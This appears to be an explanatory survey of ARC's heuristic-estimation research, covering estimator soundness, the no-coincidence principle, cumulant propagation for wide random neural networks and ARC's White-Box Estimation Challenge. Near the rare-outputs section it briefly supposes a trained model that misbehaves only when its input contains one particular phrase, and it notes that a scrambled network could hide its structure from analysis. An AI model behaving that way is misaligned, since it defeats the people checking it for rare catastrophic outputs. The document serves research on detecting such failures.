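An estimator is *sound* if every true statement is plausible, meaning that the estimator gives it a positive probability. This requirement is demanding for statements about all whole numbers. Suppose that a property holds for every n, but the best available arguments give it a probability of only 99% for each n. If we presume independence, the probability that it holds for the first 1,000 numbers is 0.004%, and the probability that it holds for all numbers is 0. A sound estimator therefore needs arguments that the probability of an exception at n falls quickly enough, for example like 1/n² rather than 1/n.

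Christiano, Neyman and Xu also propose a quantitative version. Let |φ| be the length of φ in bits, in a code where no statement's encoding is the beginning of another's. An estimator is *ε-sound* if it assigns every true statement φ a plausibility greater than ε × 2^(−|φ|).

The dependence on length is unavoidable. Consider the first 20 binary digits of a number that no program can compute, such as the probability that a random program eventually halts. Only one of about a million possible answers is right, and an estimator may have no better option than to give each a probability of one in a million. But the values of 2^(−|φ|) for all statements add up to at most 1, so if the estimator's probabilities are well calibrated, the expected number of true statements given a probability below ε × 2^(−|φ|) is at most ε. With ε = 0.001, there would probably be none.

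Some estimators are sound for uninteresting reasons:

- An estimator that never returns 0 without a disproof is sound as long as the proof system is.
- If the estimator always follows the longest argument it has received, the defender can win by writing a longer one.
- An estimator that extrapolates from examples might give a 50% probability to any claim that has held for the first 10¹⁰⁰ cases. A true claim about all numbers never runs out of examples.
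- An estimator can reserve some probability for structure that nobody has found, whether or not there is any.

Soundness is therefore interesting only for a deductive estimator that also has the other desirable properties. Nobody is likely to prove that such an estimator is sound, because the proof would have to show that no statement is true merely by coincidence, and no known technique can show this even for a single statement.

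### A statement about its own estimate

A stronger requirement than soundness would be that every true statement has an argument that keeps its estimate close to 1, whatever arguments anyone adds later. No estimator can meet it. The method that Kurt Gödel used for his incompleteness theorems lets us write a statement D that refers to itself:

D: the plausibility of D is less than 1.

If D is true, then some set of arguments keeps the estimate for D below 1 by a fixed margin, so no argument can make D permanently certain. If D is false, its plausibility is 1, so after any set of arguments, further arguments can bring the estimate for D close to 1. By linearity, the estimates for D and its negation add up to 1, so these further arguments also bring the estimate for the negation, which is true, close to 0. In both cases, some true statement never becomes permanently certain.

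Christiano, Neyman and Xu draw the stronger conclusion that some true statement must have a plausibility below 1. That conclusion doesn't follow if the estimate for D swings between 0 and 1 forever, because D and its negation would then both have a plausibility of 1. They expect D to be true and its plausibility to be slightly below 1, reflecting the estimator's remaining uncertainty about its own soundness.

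The corresponding statement for soundness is S, "the plausibility of S is 0". If the estimator is sound, S can't be true, because a true statement must have a positive plausibility. So S is false, and soundness also requires its negation to be plausible. Both conditions hold if the estimate for S keeps swinging, like the estimates for the infinite sums. Christiano, Neyman and Xu know of no self-referential statement that rules out soundness, but they haven't shown that none exists.

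### The consistency of set theory

The hardest test for soundness that Christiano, Neyman and Xu consider is the consistency of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Gödel showed that if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that it is. A simple heuristic argument suggests that it is inconsistent. ZFC has infinitely many proofs, and if each has some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one of them almost certainly will. They think a reasonable estimator would probably apply this reasoning to any list of axioms until it received an argument about their structure. If ZFC is consistent, soundness requires such an argument to exist.

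One candidate starts from the way set theorists picture the universe of sets. They begin with the empty set and repeatedly collect all the subsets of what they have, through infinitely many stages, the first of which contain 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536 sets. Most of the axioms say that certain operations on sets always give sets. If some stage is closed under all of these operations, the axioms are true within it, so they can't contradict each other. Such a stage exists if there is an *inaccessible cardinal*, an infinite size too large to reach from below by these operations. ZFC cannot prove that there is one, and Christiano, Neyman and Xu have "no idea whatsoever" whether its existence is heuristically plausible. But the construction at least gives a reason to treat ZFC differently from an arbitrary list of axioms.

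The other candidate adds a rule to the estimator, under which a proof that there is a convincing argument for a statement counts as an argument for the statement. For each finite list of its axioms, ZFC can prove that the list is consistent, and it can also prove that it can always do this. Under the new rule, each finite list would therefore be almost certainly consistent. There are only countably many finite lists, so they would almost certainly all be consistent. Any contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so ZFC would be almost certainly consistent too.

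Löb's theorem makes a rule of this kind useless in an ordinary proof system, because a system that can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" can already prove φ. Christiano, Neyman and Xu think that an estimator might escape this, because it would treat the existence of an argument only as a defeasible reason. But the infinite sums suggest that the rule would need care. For X, we can be nearly certain that some arguments raise the estimate above 100 and others lower it below −100. Without an actual estimator, Christiano, Neyman and Xu think it is too early to decide whether either argument for consistency works.

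They also think that most unprovable truths are more ordinary. Suppose a complicated function f takes the values 0 and 1 with no apparent pattern, and someone claims that for every N above 100, more than 1% of the values f(1), ..., f(N) are 1. If the values behave like coin tosses, the claim is false with probability less than 10⁻²⁸. But a proof would have to use some special structure in f, and f may not have any. The mathematician John Conway called statements with a convincing heuristic argument "probvious".

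### Do regularities always have a reason?

If a sound deductive estimator exists, there should be a heuristic argument behind every regularity that mathematicians notice. From this, Christiano, Neyman and Xu predict that people will find these arguments, usually quickly. The same prediction about proofs would fail badly, since anyone can find a conjecture in an afternoon of experimenting with numbers that is probably true but nobody will prove for decades. They believe that mathematicians have adequately explained a significant majority of the well-studied regularities, and that a thorough investigation of an unexplained one would very likely succeed within months or years.

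The bias in the remainders of consecutive primes fits this prediction well, because the paper that reported it also derived it from the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture. Chebyshev's bias fits less well, because it took many decades to explain. Christiano, Neyman and Xu don't count how many regularities have been explained and how many haven't. "Explained" here means only that mathematicians found the argument convincing. They also exclude consistency statements, which they consider the best candidate for a counterexample.

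Gowers has proposed a similar *no-coincidence principle*, that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, there should be an explanation that would make this unsurprising.

The opposite view is that some statements are true for no reason. A commenter on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a post by ARC researchers about Gowers's idea, calls the general principle "almost certainly false". The commenter notes that some patterns hold for an enormous range of numbers before they break, and that some short theorems have only astronomically long proofs, and argues that it would be a strange coincidence if the two never occurred together. The commenter also cites Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that the only way to find out what many simple programs do is to run them. There may then be no reason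 why a particular program stops after exactly 100 steps.

Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that the principle does not cover such cases. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true, and none of the ten needs a reason. A reason is needed only when a coincidence is too unlikely for the number of chances it had, which is the same comparison between probability and length as in ε-soundness. This answers the example of the program that stops after 100 steps, but not the commenter's further objection that any formal system of heuristic arguments will have its own unprovable statements, some of which will look like coincidences. ARC researchers do not claim to have ruled this out.

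*A computational no-coincidence principle*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2025, states a conjecture that makes part of the disagreement precise. It concerns *reversible* circuits, which turn 3n input bits into 3n output bits so that different inputs always give different outputs. Let P be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros, and if the circuit behaves randomly, each gives an output ending in n zeros with probability about 2⁻ⁿ, so P holds by chance with probability about e^(−2ⁿ). For n = 10, this is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. The conjecture is that there is a fast program that accepts or rejects a circuit together with a reasonably short piece of advice, and that meets two conditions. For every circuit with property P, some advice makes the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice does.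 The advice plays the role of a heuristic argument that P is plausible. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC researchers, like most complexity theorists, believe is false.

The evidence for the conjecture is thin. Neyman reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, those with property P had an obvious structure that explained it, but this may not be true of large circuits. ARC researchers say that many theoretical computer scientists expect the conjecture to be false, and think that it probably can't be proved from ZFC even if it is true. A disproof would make ARC researchers doubt that trained neural networks can be explained in the sense they want. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) takes no side, but it proposes a version of the conjecture for random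 neural networks and shows that their outputs are nearly independent under suitable conditions.

### Is there one right default?

A sound estimator could still start from a poor default. Logicians have long known that default estimates often depend on how someone describes a problem. Suppose we know only that the side of a square is between 0 and 2 metres. If we treat every length as equally likely, the side is less than 1 metre with probability ½. But if we treat every area between 0 and 4 square metres as equally likely, the probability is ¼.

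Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller studied this problem for systems that reason with probabilities in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*. They show that a system whose conclusions don't depend on the choice of description must give up many standard default conclusions. They suggest requiring conclusions to stay the same only under some changes of description.

The presumption of independence has the same weakness. Its estimate for the density of the primes was twice as high when we tested divisibility only by primes up to √x as when we tested all primes below x. Given a proof that the two tests are equivalent, respect for proofs would force the two estimates to agree, but it wouldn't determine what their common value should be.

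Christiano, Neyman and Xu think their default of setting unknown cumulants to 0 is better than nothing but not the right one. Suppose y₁, ..., y₅ each have mean 0 and variance 1, neighbours have covariance 0.9, and nobody has calculated the other covariances. If we set those to 0, the variance of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅ comes out as 5 − 7.2 = −2.2, but a variance can't be negative. Maximum entropy gives a better default here, with covariances of 0.81 for variables two places apart, 0.729 for three and 0.656 for four. The variance is then about 1.06.

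No default this good is known for the permanent of a *positive semi-definite* matrix, one whose entries are the inner products of a list of vectors. This permanent is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. But suppose someone calculates only some of its n! products and finds that they add up to −50. Returning 0 as the estimate would then mean assuming that the remaining products add up to exactly +50, which there is no reason to believe. Christiano, Neyman and Xu know a better estimate when the calculated products have a special algebraic pattern, but not in general. They describe the same difficulty for variances. They write that if there were nothing better than 0 to return, this would call into question some of their optimism about heuristic estimates.

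## Cumulant methods for random neural networks

For most computations, nobody can say how much error comes from setting unknown cumulants to zero, but for wide neural networks with random weights, researchers can measure this error and partly prove how large it is. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues published a form of cumulant propagation for these networks that beats Monte Carlo sampling in theory and, when the networks are wide and not too deep, in experiments.

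### Why sampling became the benchmark

Until 2025 ARC mostly judged estimators by whether their estimates were consistent with one another. Neyman (2025), in *ARC progress update*, writes that ARC had no particular benchmark for deciding when a method was good enough. ARC's new benchmark is the *matching sampling principle*, the goal of doing at least as well as random sampling in the same time.

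The goal comes from a concern about rare failures. Suppose a developer has a program that labels each output of an AI model as catastrophic or harmless, and she wants to train the model until catastrophic outputs are extremely unlikely. Sampling is impractical for such rare events, so she can't use it to check whether further training helps.

Neyman gives an example of how knowing a model's structure could help estimate the probability of a rare output. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million, and the model's structure shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes about 3 million. This method relies on the conditions being independent. If the same inputs trigger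 all three, the probability of a catastrophe is one in a million, a trillion times higher.

Neyman uses an example to argue that an estimator could plausibly always keep up with sampling without extrapolating from samples. The example is a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although treating its gates as independent gives 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. With 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, a gap this large can't be due to chance, so some structure in the circuit must cause it. For instance, its gates might share inputs, and an argument could point out the resulting correlations. Alternatively, the output might depend on only 10 of the bits and be 1 for 502 of their 1,024 combinations. No argument could explain the number 502, but one could point out that only 10 bits matter. The estimator could then check all 1,024 combinations in about a tenth of the time sampling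 takes.

The claim that such a gap always has a findable cause is the no-coincidence principle, which ARC has not proved. ARC also requires the estimator to be *mechanistic*, an informal term that means roughly the same as "deductive" in the 2022 paper.

### One layer by hand

Wu and colleagues study *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), a simple kind of neural network. An MLP passes a list of n numbers through a series of layers, and n is its *width*. Each layer multiplies the list by an n × n matrix of weights, so every neuron receives a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. The layer then applies a fixed *activation function* to each sum. The usual choice here is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. A final weight matrix produces the outputs.

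The inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and the weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2/n. The estimator is given the weights of one particular network and estimates that network's average output over all inputs. Most theoretical work on random networks instead fixes the input and averages over the weights. Here, averaging over the weights serves only to measure the typical size of the errors.

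The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K. With K = 2 it tracks only means and covariances, and we can follow it by hand in a network of width 2. Suppose the first layer calculates

z₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and z₂ = x₁.

Both sums have mean 0. The first has variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, the second also has variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. These values are exact, and z₁ and z₂ are exactly Gaussian.

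Next we apply ReLU. For a standard Gaussian z, the average of ReLU(z) is 1/√(2π), or 0.399, and the average of its square is ½. So each neuron's output has mean 0.399 and variance 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341. The algorithm estimates the covariance of the outputs by multiplying the covariance of the sums by the average slope of ReLU at each neuron. The slope is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative, so it averages ½, and the estimate is 0.6 × ½ × ½ = 0.15, compared with a true covariance of 0.180.

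Suppose a neuron in the next layer receives the first output minus the second. This difference has mean 0, and the algorithm estimates its variance as 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.382. The algorithm then treats the difference as Gaussian and estimates its average after ReLU as 0.399 × √0.382 = 0.246.

| Method | Variance of the difference | Average after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Mean propagation (K = 1) | 0.682 | 0.329 |
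| Covariance propagation (K = 2) | 0.382 | 0.246 |
| True value | 0.322 | 0.178 |

Unlike the 2022 version, mean propagation here also tracks the average variance of the neurons. It still presumes that different neurons are independent, so it misses their covariance and overestimates the variance of the difference.

Covariance propagation gives a better estimate, but it is still 38% too high. Part of the error comes from using 0.15 instead of 0.180. The rest comes from treating the difference as Gaussian, although it is exactly 0 about 35% of the time, when z₁ and z₂ are both negative. Both problems shrink as the network gets wider. A neuron that sums hundreds of randomly weighted terms is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem, and the covariance between two neurons is typically only about 1/√n.

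### Higher cumulants

For larger K, each layer again has two steps. Applying the weight matrix is the simple one, because cumulants are linear in each argument. Each third-order cumulant of the resulting sums is a weighted total of the third-order cumulants of the previous layer's outputs, and each coefficient is a product of three weights.

The activation function is harder because ReLU is neither a sum nor a product. The algorithm writes it as a series of *Hermite polynomials*, 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, which are uncorrelated with one another when z is a standard Gaussian. For ReLU the series begins

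0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) + ...

The algorithm calculates a separate series for each neuron, using a Gaussian with that neuron's estimated mean and variance. It can then apply a formula similar to the Leonov–Shiryaev formula, which gives the cumulants of the outputs as a sum over ways of connecting the cumulants of the inputs. If two neurons receive jointly Gaussian sums with variance 1 and covariance ρ, the formula gives

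Cov(ReLU(z₁), ReLU(z₂)) = 0.25ρ + 0.080ρ² + 0.007ρ⁴ + ...

In the example, ρ was 0.6 and we used only the first term. In a network of width 256, ρ is typically about 1/16, so the second term is only 2% of the first. The algorithm can therefore drop most terms of the formula.

However, this shortcut fails when a neuron appears more than once in a cumulant. For example, a neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, so ρ is 1, and the first term gives 0.25 when the true variance is 0.341. Widening the network doesn't reduce this error. Wu and colleagues solve this with *power cumulants*. When a neuron appears several times, their algorithm expands the corresponding power of the activation function, such as ReLU(z)², instead of combining several copies of the series for ReLU(z). This is why we calculated the average square exactly in the example.

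The algorithm makes a second adjustment when K is odd. Cumulants in which every neuron appears an even number of times, such as κ(X₁, X₁, X₂, X₂), are larger than those of the same order in which all the neurons are different. With K = 3, leaving out all the fourth-order cumulants would therefore make the error too large. The algorithm instead adds up κ(Xᵢ, Xᵢ, Xⱼ, Xⱼ) over all pairs i and j and tracks only the total, called the *trace*. With K = 1, the corresponding number is the total variance, which mean propagation tracked in the example.

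When Wu and colleagues ran the algorithm without these two adjustments, its error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider, and it performed worse than sampling. ARC's post *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes the discovery of such details to the new goal.

The algorithm's running time and memory grow quickly with K. There are about nᴷ cumulants of order K, and passing them through a weight matrix takes about nᴷ⁺¹ steps. For K ≥ 3, the cumulants of order K follow a pattern that lets the algorithm store them in a *factorised* form with about nᴷ⁻¹ numbers. At width 256 and K = 3, this is tens of thousands of numbers instead of 17 million. The factorised version gives the same estimate about n times faster, ignoring constant factors.

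### What the theorems guarantee

To reach an average squared error of ε², sampling needs about 1/ε² runs of the network, and each run takes about n² steps, so the total time is proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove two theorems that compare their algorithms with this running time.

The basic algorithm reaches an error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², which matches sampling. The factorised version reaches the same error in time of order n/ε², which is n times faster, provided that ε² is at most of order 1/n². Both theorems hold as n grows, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. The target ε can shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The error is averaged over the random weights, so it could be much larger for a particular network.

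Tracking cumulants up to order K provably gives a squared error of order 1/nᴷ, so the algorithm picks the smallest K for which 1/nᴷ is at most ε². The least favourable case is when ε² is slightly below 1/nᴷ⁻¹, just too strict for K − 1. The basic algorithm then takes nᴷ⁺¹ ≈ n²/ε² steps, and the factorised version takes nᴷ ≈ n/ε². When ε² is exactly 1/nᴷ, both bounds improve by a factor of n, to n/ε² and 1/ε².

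These results prove that setting the higher cumulants to zero, a default that was only a guess in 2022, is accurate on average in wide random networks with polynomial activations. The theorem also gives the rate at which the error shrinks. The justification depends on the distribution of the weights, which is the limitation that led Christiano and colleagues to reject accuracy as a general criterion in 2024.

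ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorems don't cover the networks that Wu and colleagues used in most of their experiments. They believe the proofs would extend to general activation functions with more work. The theorems also give no guarantee at any particular width, because the constants depend on the depth in an unknown way.

### Experiments

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms with K from 1 to 4 on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They averaged the errors over five random networks for each setting. They estimated the true averages from 2³⁴ samples per network, about 17 billion, which took far more computation than any of the algorithms.

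At width 256 with 4 hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The range is so wide because each increase in K improves accuracy but requires much more computation. By their operation counts, mean propagation takes about as much computation as running the network on two inputs, while covariance propagation takes about as much as 900 runs.

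The factorised versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with 2 hidden layers, but did worse than sampling with 8 hidden layers when K was 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling does, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. Results were similar for networks using GELU and tanh, two other common activation functions.

The error of the basic algorithm fell like 1/nᴷ in wide ReLU networks, as the theorems predict for polynomials. In narrow networks, the algorithms performed poorly, and tracking more cumulants could make the estimate worse, as it did for z⁶ − 15z².

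These comparisons count arithmetic operations and assume efficient routines for symmetric arrays, which Wu and colleagues did not write. Measured by actual running time, their algorithms still outperformed sampling in networks with 2 hidden layers but often did worse in deeper ones. They attribute this mainly to a small fraction of the operations that run in slow Python code, and expect better programming to fix it.

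### Rare outputs

The experiment closest to ARC's motivation replaced the last activation function with one that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of a rare event. The networks had width 256 and four hidden layers, and the algorithm tracked cumulants up to K = 3. This took about as much computation as 5,695 samples.

For an event 100 times rarer than 1 in 5,695, or about 2 in a million, sampling returns 0 about 99% of the time. In the other 1%, its estimate is about 100 times too high. Cumulant propagation had a typical error of less than 30% at this probability. It beat all the alternatives until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1 in 5,695. Beyond that, no method did much better than always estimating 0.

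Comparing cumulant propagation with two of the alternatives suggests why it worked. One alternative used samples to estimate the mean and variance of each final sum and assumed the sum was Gaussian. It performed about the same when cumulant propagation supplied the mean and variance, so most of its error came from leaving out the third cumulant. The other also estimated the third cumulant from samples and did better, but cumulant propagation calculated that cumulant more accurately.

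This rare event is a favourable case because it is an unusually large value of a nearly Gaussian sum. A trained model that misbehaves only when its input contains one particular phrase would be a much harder case, because its low-order cumulants might contain almost no sign of that phrase.

### Training without samples

The estimates are differentiable, so we can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect them. A developer could therefore train a network by adjusting its weights to reduce the estimated loss, without running it on any inputs. Wu and colleagues hope this would produce models that avoid dangerous events too rare to appear in any training sample.

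They tested the idea by training a small network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, both with 4 hidden layers. They joined the two networks into one that gives both halves the same input. Covariance propagation then supplies everything needed for the average squared difference between their outputs A and B, because

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

Training on this estimate worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with a similar number of operations. The estimate may be wrong in the same direction at every training step, while the random errors of ordinary training tend to cancel out. The guarantees also apply only to random weights, and the smaller network's weights stop being random as soon as training begins.

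### The problem of depth

Sampling is as accurate for a deep network as for a shallow one with the same output variance, but the error of cumulant propagation grows with depth because each layer's estimates are computed from the approximate estimates of the layer before. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and the constant depends only on K. In their experiments at width 256, the error grew roughly like Lᴷ for large L, as the conjecture predicts. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and nobody knows whether any mechanistic method can match sampling when the depth grows along with the width.

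In 2026, ARC announced the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd, and acknowledged that its own methods "break down as the depth grows." Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of every neuron within a fixed budget of operations. They may use any method, including sampling. AIcrowd ranks entries by their error in the last layer and also reports the error over all layers, to show where it accumulates.

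| Networks | Width | Hidden layers | L/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiments of Wu and colleagues | 256 | 4 | 1/64 |
| Warm-up round | 256 | 8 | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 |

Phase 1 began on 18 June 2026 and used networks with 32 layers, up from 8 (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). The best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling, so the organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026). If the conjecture is right and the bound is close to the actual error, covariance propagation should have a squared error about 64 times smaller in Phase 2 than in Phase 1.

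Both phases allow about as many operations as 65,000 runs of the network. By Wu and colleagues' operation counts, the published algorithm needs only a few percent of that for covariance propagation, but would exceed the budget in both phases if it tracked third-order cumulants. The contest may count operations somewhat differently, and an entrant could track only some of the third-order cumulants.

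Entrants' methods are self-reported. In *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, an entrant under the name skibidi toilet (2026) describes a Phase 1 method that does not rely on cumulants. Doubling the input to these ReLU networks doubles the value of every neuron, so a neuron's average over Gaussian inputs equals the average length of an input times the neuron's average over inputs of length 1. The method calculates the first factor exactly and estimates the second with *cubature*, which evaluates a function at carefully chosen points.

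*A technique census of Phase 1*, a post on the contest forum, warns that the published methods are a heavily selected sample. It cites one entrant who scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all without a published description. So the public record doesn't show how well the best entrants handled depth.

ARC still strongly expects the best possible algorithms for this problem to be mechanistic. It says in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, though the main prizes depend only on the score. Phase 2 accepts submissions until 17 October 2026, so it has no final results yet.

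### Deduction and projection

Cumulant propagation is an example of a *deduction–projection estimator*, which alternates between two steps. *Deduction* carries the calculation forward exactly, which usually makes the intermediate result more complicated. *Projection* then replaces that result with the closest member of a simpler family. Covariance propagation, for example, replaces the distribution of each layer with a joint Gaussian. In practice, Wu and colleagues' algorithm combines the two steps and never calculates the exact intermediate result.

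The method is easiest to follow in one of the random-product problems from ARC's May 2026 post. Given k vectors, we want the probability that a random vector x is within 90° of all of them. This probability is the average over x of a product of k factors, each 1 if x is within 90° of the corresponding vector and 0 otherwise.

If a, b and c are unit vectors, each at 60° to the other two, and x points in a uniformly random direction, then a·x, b·x and c·x are each positive with probability 1/2. The presumption of independence therefore gives 1/8 for the probability that all three are positive. The true probability is higher, 1/4, because vectors at 60° to each other have positively correlated dot products with x.

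Suppose we simplify each intermediate result to a constant plus a weighted sum of the coordinates of x, choosing the function with the smallest average squared error. With x Gaussian, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The condition for a becomes ½ + 0.399 (a·x), where a·x is the dot product.
2. We multiply this by the exact condition for b and simplify the result to 0.330 + 0.199 (a·x + b·x).
3. We multiply by the exact condition for c and take the average, which is 0.244.

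The estimate is within 3% of the truth. Keeping only the constant at each step would have given ½, ¼ and ⅛, the same as presuming independence. With more vectors, we still store only one constant and n coefficients. Keeping higher powers of the coordinates gives a more accurate answer but takes more computation.

The estimator uses the distribution of the remaining factors to choose which parts of the intermediate result to keep. The Alignment Research Center calls this step *mechanistic L² sketching*. Let f be the product of those factors, which is random because the later vectors are random. The estimator calculates the average of f(x) × f(y) for every pair of points x and y. The *eigenfunctions* of this table of averages are patterns ranked by how strongly a typical f contains them. The estimator keeps the parts of the intermediate result that match the top-ranked patterns, and the strongest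 pattern it discards determines the largest possible error.

Finding these patterns requires a lot of symmetry. For random vectors with no preferred direction, the patterns are the low-degree polynomials used above. In 2025 Neyman reported no general way to find them for vectors drawn from a lopsided distribution or chosen by a learning algorithm.

### Trained networks

The algorithm for random networks takes no heuristic arguments, so Π is empty in the notation G(Y | Π). The choice of K replaces the list of cumulants that people could supply to the 2022 algorithm. This makes sense because random weights have no particular structure on which to base an argument. The algorithm still presumes independence by default for every cumulant it doesn't track.

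Training can make this default wrong. ARC expects that particular high-order cumulants can become important in a trained network, and that the estimator will need *advice* about which ones to track. ARC wants to produce this advice during training, updating it each time the weights change. Under one version of the matching sampling principle, finding the advice should take no longer than training, up to a constant factor.

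One reason to watch the training is that a network's structure may not be visible in its finished weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except what the program does. If someone scrambled a network this way, even a very good method of analysing its weights could fail.

ARC's current idea is to treat trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, so that methods for random networks would apply again. ARC concedes that this doesn't quite work as stated. For example, a network might first compute a complicated function of its own weights, and the important structure could be in the result.

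In 2025, Neyman described progress on the limited case of a network with one very wide hidden layer, where only the second layer of weights is trained. He did not expect cumulant propagation to work there, because the trained weights can make high-order cumulants larger than low-order ones. The proposed method instead expresses the cumulants of the final sum as an infinite series, using quantities supplied by the advice. Summing this series efficiently was still an open problem.

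*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that ARC has not fully understood "a single non-trivial problem" in which an estimator must identify structure and use it. It adds that good solutions to simple examples would be a huge win, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".
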